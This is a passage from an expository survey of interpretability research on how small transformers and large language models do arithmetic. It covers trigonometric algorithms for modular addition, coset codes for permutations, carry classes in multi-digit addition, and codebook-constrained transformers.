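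Nanda and colleagues then removed frequencies from the network's scores and measured the loss, the penalty for giving the right answer a low probability. Removing any of the five key frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing any other frequency did not raise it, and removing everything except the key frequencies cut it by 70%.

They found the same dependence earlier in the network. Ten directions in the MLP's activations correspond to the sine and cosine at each key frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. They also replaced 433 of the 512 MLP units with formulas, each built from sines and cosines at a single frequency. This raised the loss by 3% and did not change accuracy.

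These experiments establish that the answer depends almost entirely on a few waves. In effect, they test sufficiency, and they show that ten continuous quantities suffice without being rounded to a list of codes. However, the experiments used only the 12,769 actual inputs, so they do not show how the network would treat an angle that corresponds to none of the 113 numbers.

The waves also developed gradually. The networks generalized only with weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, or some similar pressure. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, the main network shifted from memorized answers to the key frequencies, although its test loss hardly moved. The test loss fell suddenly only later, as weight decay removed the remains of the memorized solution. A sudden jump in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has just acquired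 discrete symbols. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how networks compute, describes this analysis as the most complete demonstration of using a known mechanism to track training.

### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the rotation algorithm the "Clock" and described a second one, the "Pizza", which starts from the average of the two points. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some they fixed the attention so that every position always had the same weight. This attention can add the two embeddings but cannot multiply them. The networks with fixed attention used the Pizza algorithm.

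For 7 + 8 modulo 12, the average of the points at 210° and 240° lies at 225°, just inside the circle. Doubling that angle gives 450°, or 90°, so the answer is again 3. The numbers 0 and 3 also sum to 3, and their average lies at 45°, closer to the centre. Doubling that angle also gives 90°. The averages for all pairs that sum to 3 modulo 12 lie on one line through the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the disc divides into slices.

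The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both average to the exact centre, though their sums are 8 and 10. In general, the Pizza score for a candidate *c* is

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is the Clock score times a factor that shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle.

Zhong and colleagues used this factor to tell the algorithms apart. When they kept only one circle in the embeddings of a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula explained 75%. With three circles, that network answered 91.4% of questions correctly, while one with ordinary attention answered all of them correctly. They also trained networks that blended fixed and ordinary attention, and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms.

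Many of Zhong and colleagues' networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, met their criterion for circular embeddings. The criterion was strict, requiring the four main directions of variation to be almost pure waves. But some of the other networks placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left those algorithms for later work. The trigonometric account is therefore well supported for the networks that researchers have analysed closely, but much less so as an account of all networks that can add.

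Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different. They looked at the inputs to the first MLP layer in hundreds of networks that add modulo 59. The Clock should produce a ring there, with one point for each answer. Networks with ordinary attention instead produced a filled disc, as did networks with fixed attention and a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Two directions explained over 99% of the variance for each frequency. A rough ring appeared only in the final scores.

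The two kinds of network still differ. Zhong and colleagues measured how a small change to each number's embedding would affect the scores. The effects of changing the first and second numbers were 99% similar in their Pizza network but only 33% similar in their Clock network. On either account, though, the network computes with positions in a plane. In the disc, pairs with the same answer are spread along a line, and the lines for all 59 answers cross near the centre, so clustering nearby states would mix pairs with different answers and separate pairs with the same answer.

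### How the MLP doubles an angle

The Pizza algorithm depends on the MLP to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues ran every input to check that it does, and Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. In the networks they studied, each MLP unit responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase *φ*, an angle that sets which sums it responds to most. Its input is proportional to cos(*s*/2 + *φ*), where *s* = *w*(*a* + *b*) is the angle of the sum. The unit sets negative inputs to zero (ReLU) and passes the result to the scores as a wave with phase 2*φ*.

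The phases are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(*s*/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = (2/3) cos(*s* − *wc*),

taken over one full turn. The right-hand side is the Clock score. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle under a curve, as in the school method for estimating an area. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, the sum of the rectangles was within 3% to 5% of the true integral for each of its four frequencies. They trained 151 networks in all. In 100 of these, every unit had the same main frequency in its input and output, and among those networks the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

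Yip and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on the error from the weights, without running the network on every input. The limit was loose, between 48% and 70%, but it depends only on how steep the curve can be, so it applies equally to angles between those of the 59 numbers. This part of the network therefore approximates a formula for continuous angles, and the number of rectangles depends on how many units the MLP has rather than on how many numbers there are to add.

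They also found how the network handles opposite numbers. Most units also respond, more weakly, at twice their main frequency, and this second response favours the right answer in exactly the cases where the Pizza score is weak. As a result, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the final scores of this supposed Pizza network, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula.

### Waves or subsets?

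The same unit can often be described in terms of sets instead of waves. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on, a set of equally spaced numbers called a coset. A unit that computes this wave is also sorting numbers by their remainder modulo 6. Both descriptions are of the same function, so no experiment could favour one over the other. In the simplest case, which exists for any even modulus, the wave is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) reports that two of its four networks for addition modulo 118 used this wave.

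Cosets would allow a network to add with a true vocabulary of remainders. To add modulo 91, which is 7 × 13, a network could find the answer modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then combine the results. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the only possible answer is 10. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, this works whenever the factors have no common divisor greater than 1.

But 59 and 113 are prime, so they have no smaller factors to use. A wave then gives similar values to numbers that are close together on its circle, without giving any large group exactly the same value. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) call a group of numbers with similar values an approximate coset. They argue that all the known solutions are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which each frequency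 narrows the answer to an approximate coset and combining several frequencies leaves one number.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies this needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their formula implies that six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% less than the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five. McCracken and colleagues also trained transformers and MLPs with many different moduli, and the number of frequencies grew roughly as predicted.

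When these researchers trained networks to add modulo 66, the networks favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets. This suggests that training can favour discrete structure when the task allows it. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that produce no exact cosets. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the units for the two types of frequency, so exact cosets look like a special case of the wave mechanism.

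One way to choose between the descriptions is to check whether the strength of a unit's response matters. If a unit only signals that the answer belongs to some set, replacing every positive response with 1 should preserve the computation. It would not do so in the integral that Yip and colleagues derived. A unit that is fully on for half the circle and off for the other half has no component at twice its frequency, so the integral would be exactly zero for every candidate answer, and the main frequencies would contribute nothing. These transformers therefore compute the answer from the strength of the responses, which a list of active sets would leave out.

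### Permutations and exact subsets

The case for discrete codes is stronger when the task has more subsets available. A permutation is a rearrangement of a list, and a list of five items has 120 of them. Performing one permutation after another gives a permutation, so a network can learn to "multiply" permutations much as it learns to add. Permutations and the numbers in modular addition both form groups, which are sets whose elements combine by a rule that can always be undone.

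Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks learn all such tasks using representation theory, which assigns each element a matrix so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the proposal reduces to the trigonometric algorithm. For permutations, the network would multiply the matrices of its two inputs and compare the result with the matrix of each possible answer. The proposed formula explained 95% to 98% of the variance in the scores of four networks trained on addition modulo 113, but only 59% in a network trained on permutations of five items.

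Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the permutation experiments in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. Their networks were MLPs with one hidden layer, not transformers. Almost every hidden unit took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset.

The simplest units track parity. Every permutation is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes to produce it. A parity unit might receive +1 from an even first permutation and −1 from an odd one, then −1 from an even second permutation and +1 from an odd one. If both permutations have the same parity, the inputs cancel and the product is even. Otherwise the inputs add up to 2 or −2, and the product is odd.

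Other units use more values. In one example, the first permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which of five cosets it belongs to, and the second does the same. The two contributions cancel exactly when the product puts a particular item in a particular position. Together, the 25 combinations of item and position identify any of the 120 permutations. This is close to a vocabulary, since each unit reduces 120 inputs to five values and combines them by a fixed rule.

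Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five items and 100 on permutations of six. For most units, variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the total variation, so these units carried almost no information beyond the coset for later computation to use. When they removed every unit that did not group its values by coset, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 five-item networks.

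Chughtai and colleagues interpreted the networks in terms of matrices, while Stander and colleagues interpreted the same kind of network in terms of cosets. Either account would explain the correlations that Chughtai and colleagues reported, because a function that is constant on cosets can be written using only a few representations, just as a parity function can be written using only one wave. Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that would distinguish the two accounts and found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the one-number matrices that encode parity. They also found that units for the same coset had similar effects on the scores, with an average correlation of 81%. The correlation was about zero for units whose subgroups were related but different, even though these units often shared a representation.

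Interventions also supported the coset account. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing the signs of both permutations' contributions left it at 100%, as one would expect if only cancellation matters. On the coset account, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should also help, because ReLU hides the difference between a negative total and zero, while the absolute value keeps it. When Stander and colleagues made this change without retraining the model, the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

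The networks also tolerated small amounts of random noise, but that is weaker evidence, since a continuous code spread over many units could do the same. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) have since proposed another unifying account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, so the best description of these networks is still open. Permutations offer far more opportunities for discrete codes than addition modulo a prime does. The group of permutations of five items has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, while addition modulo a prime has only the two trivial subgroups, whose cosets either put all the numbers together or separate them all.

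### When symbols change their meaning

In the experiments so far, a token such as 7 always means the same thing, so the embedding can give it a fixed angle. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on sequences of up to 200 facts such as "ab = c", in which the letters stand for elements of small groups. The assignment changes with every sequence, so a letter may stand for 3 in one and 0 in the next, and the embedding cannot give it a fixed angle. Their main model has four layers and a hidden size of 1,024, considerably larger than the others discussed here. It reached nearly perfect accuracy when given enough facts, even for groups missing from its training data.

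The model learned to copy an answer if the same question had appeared earlier, either unchanged or with its letters reversed. A single attention head did most of this copying. When the researchers took its output from a sequence with a matching fact and inserted it into a sequence without one, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The head also copied a wrong answer if the researchers put one in the sequence.

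Another method uses the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged, as 0 does in addition. If "dc = c" has appeared, *d* must be the identity, so "dp =" should continue with *p*. One head raises the scores of both letters in the question, and another lowers the score of the letter that earlier facts identify as the identity.

The third method is elimination. Suppose *k*, *m* and *t* form a group, and the sequence contains "mm = t" and "mk = m". Multiplying *m* by different letters must give different results, so "mt =" cannot be *t* or *m*, and the answer must be *k*. Todd and colleagues found a 16-dimensional part of the hidden state that holds the set of letters in the group. When they moved this part from one sequence to another, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. The model was much less reliable, at about 60%, on questions that require chaining several facts.

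Todd and colleagues call these mechanisms symbolic, in contrast to the geometric ones that networks learn for tokens with fixed meanings. The term fits how the model uses its tokens, because its rules depend on whether two letters are the same and where they appear, and work whichever letters the sequence uses. But the researchers supplied those letters, so the experiment does not show a network forming its own vocabulary.

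It also leaves open whether the model's intermediate results are discrete. With 16 letters there are 65,536 possible sets, so the model is unlikely to have a separate code for each one. Probes on the 16-dimensional part could detect whether any given letter was in the set, which fits a sum of overlapping signals better than a list of clusters. The closest thing to a single code is the separate group formed by the hidden states for questions that involve the identity, whatever the letters are. Moving a state from the other group into this one made the model favour both letters in the question about equally, but a smoothly varying signal could have the same effect.

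### Discrete ends and a continuous middle

In ordinary modular addition, the inputs and answers are discrete because researchers built the networks that way. Between input and answer, the best-understood transformers use sines and cosines in formulas that work for any angle. Training the embeddings can produce such solutions even when a transformer's internal layers keep their random initial weights.

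When 113 numbers are spaced evenly around a single circle, the right answer still gets the highest score if the angle is wrong by up to 1.6°, half the distance between neighbours. A network with a discrete vocabulary would remove this error before scoring the answers, by treating the slightly wrong state as the nearest code.

The difference would show if the network had to reuse its result without first writing it out as a token. If each addition introduced an error of 0.5° in the same direction, the angle would be 2° off after four additions and the answer would be wrong. A network that returned to an exact code after each addition would still be right. Adding just two numbers never requires reusing a result, so training on this task puts little pressure on a network to develop exact codes.

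## What do they compute with when they add numbers digit by digit?

Small transformers that add multi-digit numbers learn to sort columns by how they handle carries. In the most closely tested networks, swapping one carry for another of the same kind leaves the answer unchanged. This is closer to an internal vocabulary than anything researchers have found in addition modulo a prime. The task may be part of the reason, because a small error in representing a carry from the units column can change the leftmost digit of the answer.

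### The three carry classes

Each digit of the answer is the last digit of *d* + *d*′ + *c*, where *d* and *d*′ are the digits in that column and *c* is the carry from the right, either 0 or 1. Whether the column passes a carry to the left depends on its carry class. Of the 100 digit pairs, 45 never pass one, 45 always do, and the 10 that sum to 9 do so only if they receive one.

If all digit pairs are equally likely, the entropy of the carry class is

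−(0.45 log₂ 0.45 + 0.10 log₂ 0.10 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45) ≈ 1.37 bits.

The class leaves out about four-fifths of the log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits in the two digits, but the missing information doesn't affect the columns further left. Two columns in the same class produce the same outgoing carry for any given incoming carry, so each class is a state in the sense that its members have the same consequences for those columns.

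The classes also combine by a simple rule. A block of columns has the class of its leftmost column, unless that column sums to 9, in which case the block has the class of the remaining columns. The units column receives no carry, so a sum of 9 there counts as "never".

In 77778 + 22222, the units sum to 10 and every other column sums to 9, so the carry from the units passes through all four remaining columns and the answer is 100000. If the first number is 77777 instead, the units sum to 9, no column produces a carry, and the answer is 099999, written with a leading zero as the networks write it. Changing one input digit by one has changed all six digits of the answer. Such long carry chains, or cascades, are rare. Only about 45 in a million random five-digit sums have a carry that starts in the units and passes through the other four columns.

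### Looking two columns back

The one-layer network that Quirke and Barez studied cannot handle long cascades of carries, because its three attention heads cover only the current column and the next two to the right. In their pseudocode for the algorithm, a column receives a carry if the column to its right sums to 10 or more, or if that column sums to 9 and the one after it sums to 10 or more. Applied to 77778 + 22222, this rule gives 099000, because the carry from the units moves only two columns to the left.

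Quirke and Barez inferred the heads' roles mainly from where each head attends and from what goes wrong when it is ablated, meaning that its output is replaced with its average. On sums without carries, ablating the head that adds the current column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while ablating either of the others raised it only to 0.08. On questions in general, the head for the next column mattered more than the head for the column beyond it, as expected, since it affects the answer more often. When they ablated all the heads at one position, usually only the next answer digit was wrong.

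These experiments show that the heads divide up the work by column. The researchers did not look for clusters in the output of the head for the next column or train probes on it, so the experiments do not show that this output takes three distinct values. The researchers also did not work out how the network produces the first two digits of the answer, which it learns by some other method.

### Resolving a long cascade

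Quirke and Barez later worked with Clement Neo on deeper networks. The latest version of *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* covers 46 networks, mostly with two or three layers and three or four heads, trained on numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Although the training data contained extra cascades, the one-layer design still got 12,621 of a million five-digit sums wrong, while a two-layer network with three heads got none wrong. Of the 46 networks, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million.

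Quirke, Neo and Barez divide addition into three sub-tasks: finding the last digit of each column's sum, the carry class of each column, and the resolved carry, which is the 0 or 1 that a column receives once any cascade has been settled. They searched each network for attention heads and MLP blocks that could perform these sub-tasks, and checked that ablating each one had the predicted effect. All 27 accurate networks that do addition had a component for every sub-task, at a position where the necessary information was available. The heads that performed each sub-task varied between networks.

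When the researchers plotted the outputs of single heads along their main directions of variation, the points formed three clusters that matched the three carry classes. However, the search selected these heads partly for having three clusters, so finding them in every selected head is weaker evidence than it seems. An earlier version of the paper also shows heads whose outputs form two clusters, and notes that its proposed algorithm would need only small changes to work with two.

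Stronger evidence comes from interchange interventions on four of the networks. When the researchers inserted activations from a sum that differed in the carry that decides a digit, only that digit changed. When the activations came from a sum of the same class, the digit stayed the same. Both results are what we would expect if the networks used a discrete vocabulary. Several heads deliver the carry, so removing just one does not break the computation.

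The researchers also gradually moved the input of the component that combines the carries from one value to the other. Its output stayed near one value, then switched in a step. They found this in networks that add numbers of 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 digits, and in networks that also subtract. A network that reads a discrete code should respond this way, although a step in the most likely digit would be weaker evidence of such a code than a step in the underlying scores.

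But the causal evidence is better for two-valued carries than for a three-valued class matching the clusters in the plots. The interventions suggest that the networks first compute a binary signal for each column, indicating whether its digits sum to at least 10. They represent the resolved carry only as they read out the answer, two tokens later in the 5- and 6-digit networks and three tokens later in the 8-digit ones. Sums of 9 must still have an effect somewhere, or the networks would fail on cascades.

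In another test, the researchers kept only the components they had identified and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. A five-digit network with 48 of its 152 components left kept 94% of its accuracy, while a random set of 48 kept none. When the researchers instead filled in the missing components with activations from other sums, a harsher test, the network kept 62%. These results show that the researchers found most of the components the network uses to add, but those components kept their full activations, so the test does not show that a list of codes would be enough.

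The researchers also considered a more compact vocabulary, in which the network would store each column's sum as one of 19 values, from 0 to 18. This value determines both the last digit and the carry class. They abandoned the idea because the network still calculated the last digits separately, one step at a time, as it wrote the answer. They suggest that the network learns the column sums early in training, because these are enough for easy questions, and that further training creates no pressure to replace them with something neater.

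Subtraction has three matching classes of digit pairs. If the upper digit is smaller than the lower one, the column always borrows. If it is larger, the column never borrows. If the two are equal, the column borrows only when the column to its right does. The 100 digit pairs again split 45, 45 and 10. Networks that both add and subtract often use the same components for the two operations. In one network that started from the weights of a trained adder, 42 of the 48 inherited components were used for addition and 40 for subtraction with a positive answer, so at least 34 were used for both. A researcher therefore has to know which operation the network is performing before labeling such a component's output "carry".

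### Sorting columns, then adding the one

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found a similar division of labour in six two-layer transformers with a different design. Every position could attend to every other, and the models produced all three digits of the answer at once. Each had a 128-dimensional residual stream and two heads per layer, and trained on sums below 1,000. All six reached perfect accuracy.

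Kruthoff plotted the hidden states after each block along their two main directions of variation. After the first layer's attention block, the states separated according to whether a column's digits summed to at least 10. The first MLP block tightened these groups and separated out the sums of 9. The second layer's attention block regrouped the states by whether the column needed to receive a carry, and after the final MLP block they were grouped roughly by answer digit. One-layer networks with the same design never grouped states by whether a carry was needed, and never became fully accurate. This result and the failure of Quirke and Barez's network suggest that the second layer adds a step, in which it uses the classes of other columns to decide whether a column receives a carry.

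Ablations linked these groups to the answers. In each network, removing the more important of the two second-layer heads made the groups for "carry" and "no carry" overlap. Most digits that needed a carry still received one, but so did many that didn't need one. For sums with no carries, 52% of hundreds digits and 31% of tens digits were still correct, and the rest were off by one.

Removing the final MLP block had almost the opposite effect. On sums without carries, the network still got each digit right at least 90% of the time. But when a sum needed a carry into the hundreds, it got only about 14% of hundreds digits right. Adding one to its output corrected the other 86%, so the network had done the rest of the sum and left out the carry. In one network, removing about 86 of the block's 128 units stopped all carrying and left everything else intact.

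The final MLP block also made states that led to the same answer more similar. Kruthoff found that the range of their similarities shrank to 42%, 13% and 28% of its previous size at the three answer positions. A network that uses codes should discard irrelevant differences in this way, though some variation remained. The ablations show that these components do the carrying, but Kruthoff did not swap the carry states of different sums, so the experiments don't show that any two "carry" states are interchangeable.

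The networks' carrying also depended on the length of the numbers. Versions with room for longer inputs that were trained on three-digit sums got only 10% to 15% of six-digit sums right. After Kruthoff added just 100 six-digit examples to the training set, accuracy was close to perfect. The networks therefore seem to have learned a carrying procedure that was easy to extend but did not apply automatically to new columns.

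### Adding the values instead

A network could also find carries without any classes. In 77778 + 22222, the last four digits of each number can be read as decimals, giving 0.7778 + 0.2222 = 1.0000. The top column receives a carry because the total is at least 1. For 77777 + 22222, the total is 0.9999, so there is no carry. This method needs only a running quantity and a threshold, but the quantity must be very precise. The method would be least reliable on cascades, so a network's failure on cascades does not show that it uses symbols. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks in large language models for such a continuous quantity, which it calls the carry potential, alongside discrete carries and digits.

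Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) argue in *Arithmetic with Language Models* that small transformers compute with values. On their account, which they call "encoding-regression-decoding", a network converts the digits into internal quantities, calculates with these quantities as an ordinary curve-fitting network would, and converts the result back into digits.

A transformer with 701,000 parameters was trained to add two seven-bit binary numbers, each from 0 to 127. It has six layers that process the question and six that write the answer. It learned the task within 50 passes through three-quarters of the 16,384 possible sums and was almost perfect on the rest. It wrote the answer from right to left, which should make a symbolic method easy, because the bit just written reveals whether that column received a carry. For example, if a column contains 0 and 1 and its answer bit is 0, a carry must have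 come in and another must go out.

To find out which method the network used, Maltoni and Ferrara trained it with different sets of 4,096 sums held out. One set contained the sums whose digits were most similar to those of one chosen sum. Another contained the sums in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95. A network that calculates with values should do worse on the second set, because it was trained on no examples from the middle of the range, while the sums in the first set are scattered among values it was trained on.

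| Sums held out | Original network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Similar digits | 100% | 100% |
| Similar values | 93.7% | 82.0% |

The smaller network, based on nanoGPT, has a single stack of six layers. Both results fit the prediction. They are also evidence against a method that handles each column separately, because the training data still included every combination of two bits and a carry.

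However, the missing range is also easy to describe in digits. Every number from 32 to 63 begins with 01, and every number from 64 to 95 begins with 10. The network therefore never saw a sum in which each number began with 01 or 10, which rules out 4 of the 16 possible combinations of leading bits. A network that used a table covering two neighbouring columns, much like the one Quirke and Barez propose, would have gaps in that table and could fail on the same sums. Holding out similar digits leaves no such gap. The drop in accuracy could therefore come from calculating with values or from looking up several columns together.

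Maltoni and Ferrara also compared the network's hidden states for sums that add a number to itself. In the middle of the answer-writing layers, the distance between two states had a correlation of 0.89 with the difference in value and 0.61 with the number of differing bits. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.96. We would expect this pattern if the network converted digits to values and back. But when a binary number is added to itself, every column contains either two 0s or two 1s, so a carry never travels past the next column. The comparison therefore leaves out sums with longer carries, which are the hard cases in addition.

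In their last test, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the sum from the middle layer and then removed the directions it used. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect, so the network depends on this information. But the value of a binary number is a weighted sum of its bits, so a linear formula could also recover the value from a network with a separate code for each bit, and removing those directions would damage the codes. The distances are harder to explain with separate codes, unless the codes for higher bits are larger. The evidence for a continuous value is suggestive, and it comes from binary addition, whereas the studies that found carry codes used decimal digits.

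### Running totals in a large language model

The remaining studies concern large language models, which learn arithmetic from text along with everything else. Chen and colleagues looked for running totals in Qwen-72B as it added a series of numbers without writing down intermediate steps. In 13 + 24 + 41, for example, the model's internal state at the second plus sign might contain 37. They trained probes, which are small classifiers, to pick the correct total from ten possibilities, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. The best accuracy in the later layers fell from 100% at the second plus sign to 99% at the third, 74% at the fourth, 62% at the fifth and 37% at the final equals sign.

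The first ten layers had more stable accuracies of 92%, 92%, 92%, 87% and 75%. These layers seem to compute the total whether or not the answer depends on it. When the prompt said to ignore the sum and answer "apple", probes on the early layers recovered the total as accurately as before, while accuracy in the later layers fell.

To test whether the model uses the totals, Chen and colleagues blocked every position after the second plus sign from attending to anything before that sign. Information about the first two numbers could then reach the answer only through the state at the second plus sign. On sums of up to ten one-digit numbers, the model still answered correctly some of the time, though much less often than usual. They suggest that accuracy fell because the model had not been trained with its attention blocked.

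The experiment shows that the model's state at the plus sign holds usable information about the first two numbers, but the state could hold the two numbers separately, to be added later, rather than their total. Swapping the state from 3 + 4 with the state from 2 + 5 would help settle this, because the rest of the calculation should not change if the model keeps only the total. In the later layers, probe accuracy falls from 100% to 37% over the course of the sum. This also fits poorly with an exact code, which a model could pass along without loss.

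### Digits on circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) argues that large models do not calculate with values. If they did, small errors in the internal value should produce answers slightly above or below the correct one. Llama 3 8B instead tends to get a whole digit wrong. When it added seven numbers, most of its errors were multiples of 10 or 100, and when it added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had a single wrong digit. It makes these errors even though each number from 0 to 999 is a single token in its input, with no separate digits.

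Levy and Geva then trained a probe for each digit that maps the hidden state to a point on a circle. In base *b*, digit *t* should land at

(cos(2π*t*/*b*), sin(2π*t*/*b*)).

In base 10, the probes recovered every digit of unseen numbers 91% of the time for Llama and 92% for Mistral 7B. Base 5 came next, with 67% and 72%, and no other base reached 20%. Probes that placed the whole number on one circle were right at most about 1% of the time.

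To check whether Llama uses these circles, the researchers moved a digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10, and asked the model to add zero to the number. Changing the tens digit of 375 this way should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. A similar edit based on a linear scale of values succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles evidently affect the answer, but the model probably has other representations of the number.

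A separate code for each digit need not be discrete. A digit on a circle has an angle that could take any value, as in modular addition, and the experiment moved digits only to points that stand for other digits. Levy and Geva suggest why a model might represent numbers digit by digit. If a computation adds 1% of noise to the value 120, the result may be 121, but a 1% error in each digit is too small to turn it into another digit. The model could then correct the error before continuing, but only if it rounds each digit to the nearest valid one, which they did not test.

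### Overlapping rules of thumb

Other work suggests that large models have no single code for a number or a carry. On this view, they do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many MLP units each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer in a certain range, an answer with a certain remainder, or two identical inputs. One unit might favour answers in the sixties and another answers ending in 4, and together they would favour 64.

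Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether three Llama models use the same units for a sum written in symbols, as computer code and as a word problem. They found a small shared set. In the later layers of Llama-3-8B, keeping about 100 to 500 of these shared units per layer and averaging out the others preserved almost all of the signal for the correct answer in addition and subtraction. Removing the shared units quickly destroyed that signal, while removing the same number of random units had little effect.

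Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 units per layer corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. But both runs used the same numbers, and the copied activations came from the position where the model gives its answer. The activations may simply have supplied the finished answer, so the result is weak evidence about how the model reached it.

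The units also fit their descriptions only loosely. The researchers counted a unit as following a pattern if its match score reached 0.6. Only 54% of the shared addition units had exactly the same types of pattern in all three formats. A model could still combine such units into something like a symbol, with each answer identified by the set of units that respond to it.

### Carries in large models

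Evidence for carry codes like those in the small networks is limited. Kruthoff found a partial resemblance in Llemma 7B, a model trained for mathematics, which answered 87% of four-digit sums correctly. In its middle and later layers, the hidden states separated according to whether a column summed to at least 10 and whether it needed a carry. Removing two heads with attention patterns like those of the small networks cut its accuracy to 30%. These heads move digits as well as carries, so the drop alone does not show that the model uses a carry code.

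*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two failed attempts to change a carry directly. The first used directions trained to represent the carry, and the second transferred short stretches of the residual stream between sums. Neither supported a simple causal account of carrying, although information about the carry might still be present in a form these methods missed.

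An intervention can change a digit correctly without having found the variable that the model normally uses. In 27 + 64, for example, replacing the carry with "no carry" should lower the answer from 91 to 81. An earlier benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that a feature that allows this change was a plausible match for the models' own carry. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that such a feature can produce the expected answers through a spurious pathway.

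## What happens when a network is made to compute through discrete codes?

Researchers can build discrete codes into a network instead of searching for them after training. If one part of a transformer can only send another part vectors from a fixed list, the list is a feature of the network and not a by-product of clustering. Transformers can work well under this restriction, but that doesn't settle whether ordinary transformers compute the same way. Comparing the two kinds of network provides some evidence.

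### Codebooks inside a transformer

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran the main early experiment of this kind. They started with transformers that had already learned their task, inserted codebooks, and then trained the weights and codes together. Each attention head has its own codebook, just before the matrix that writes the head's output into the residual stream. Each MLP block has one codebook, just before the block adds its output to the stream, and the stream itself has none.

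A codebook compares the incoming vector *a* with each code *c* by cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them and ignores their lengths:

similarity = (*a* · *c*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*c*‖)

It then replaces *a* with the sum of the *k* most similar codes. Suppose the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and *a* is (3, 1). The similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89, so the output is (1, 0) if *k* = 1 and (2, 1) if *k* = 2. The outputs would be the same if *a* were (30, 10).

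Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The first is the usual penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability. The second is the mean squared difference between a codebook's input and output, which keeps the code vectors from growing longer and longer during training. This second loss adjusts only the codes, unlike the commitment loss in a vector-quantized autoencoder, which pulls the network's activations towards the codes.

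Discrete codes can severely restrict how much information a network transmits. A codebook that outputs one of 10,000 codes transmits at most 14 bits, while a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers could transmit 16,384 bits.

### A hundred states written as digits

Tamkin and colleagues tested small transformers on an artificial machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has 10 randomly chosen successors, and the machine moves to each with equal probability. The transformer receives the states as separate digits, so the sequence 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. It has four layers with four heads each and a 128-dimensional residual stream.

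This task tests state tracking rather than arithmetic, since the digits only name states and the network never has to add them. The tracking is also easy, because the last two digits always identify the current state, and the network only has to recognize them and recall what can follow. To add from right to left, a network would have to work out a carry that appears nowhere in its input.

The most informative measure is how often the transformer's own sequences move from a state to one of its permitted successors. Choosing states at random would produce a permitted move 10% of the time.

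| Codebooks | Codes active at once (*k*) | Codes available | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.77% |
| Attention only | 1 | 2,000 | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 10,000 | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 2,000 | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 20,000 | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 20,000 | 95.82% |

With codebooks on the attention heads only, the network did almost as well as before. The MLP blocks could still output any vector, but attention is the only route between positions, so all information from earlier digits had to reach a position as codes, one from each head.

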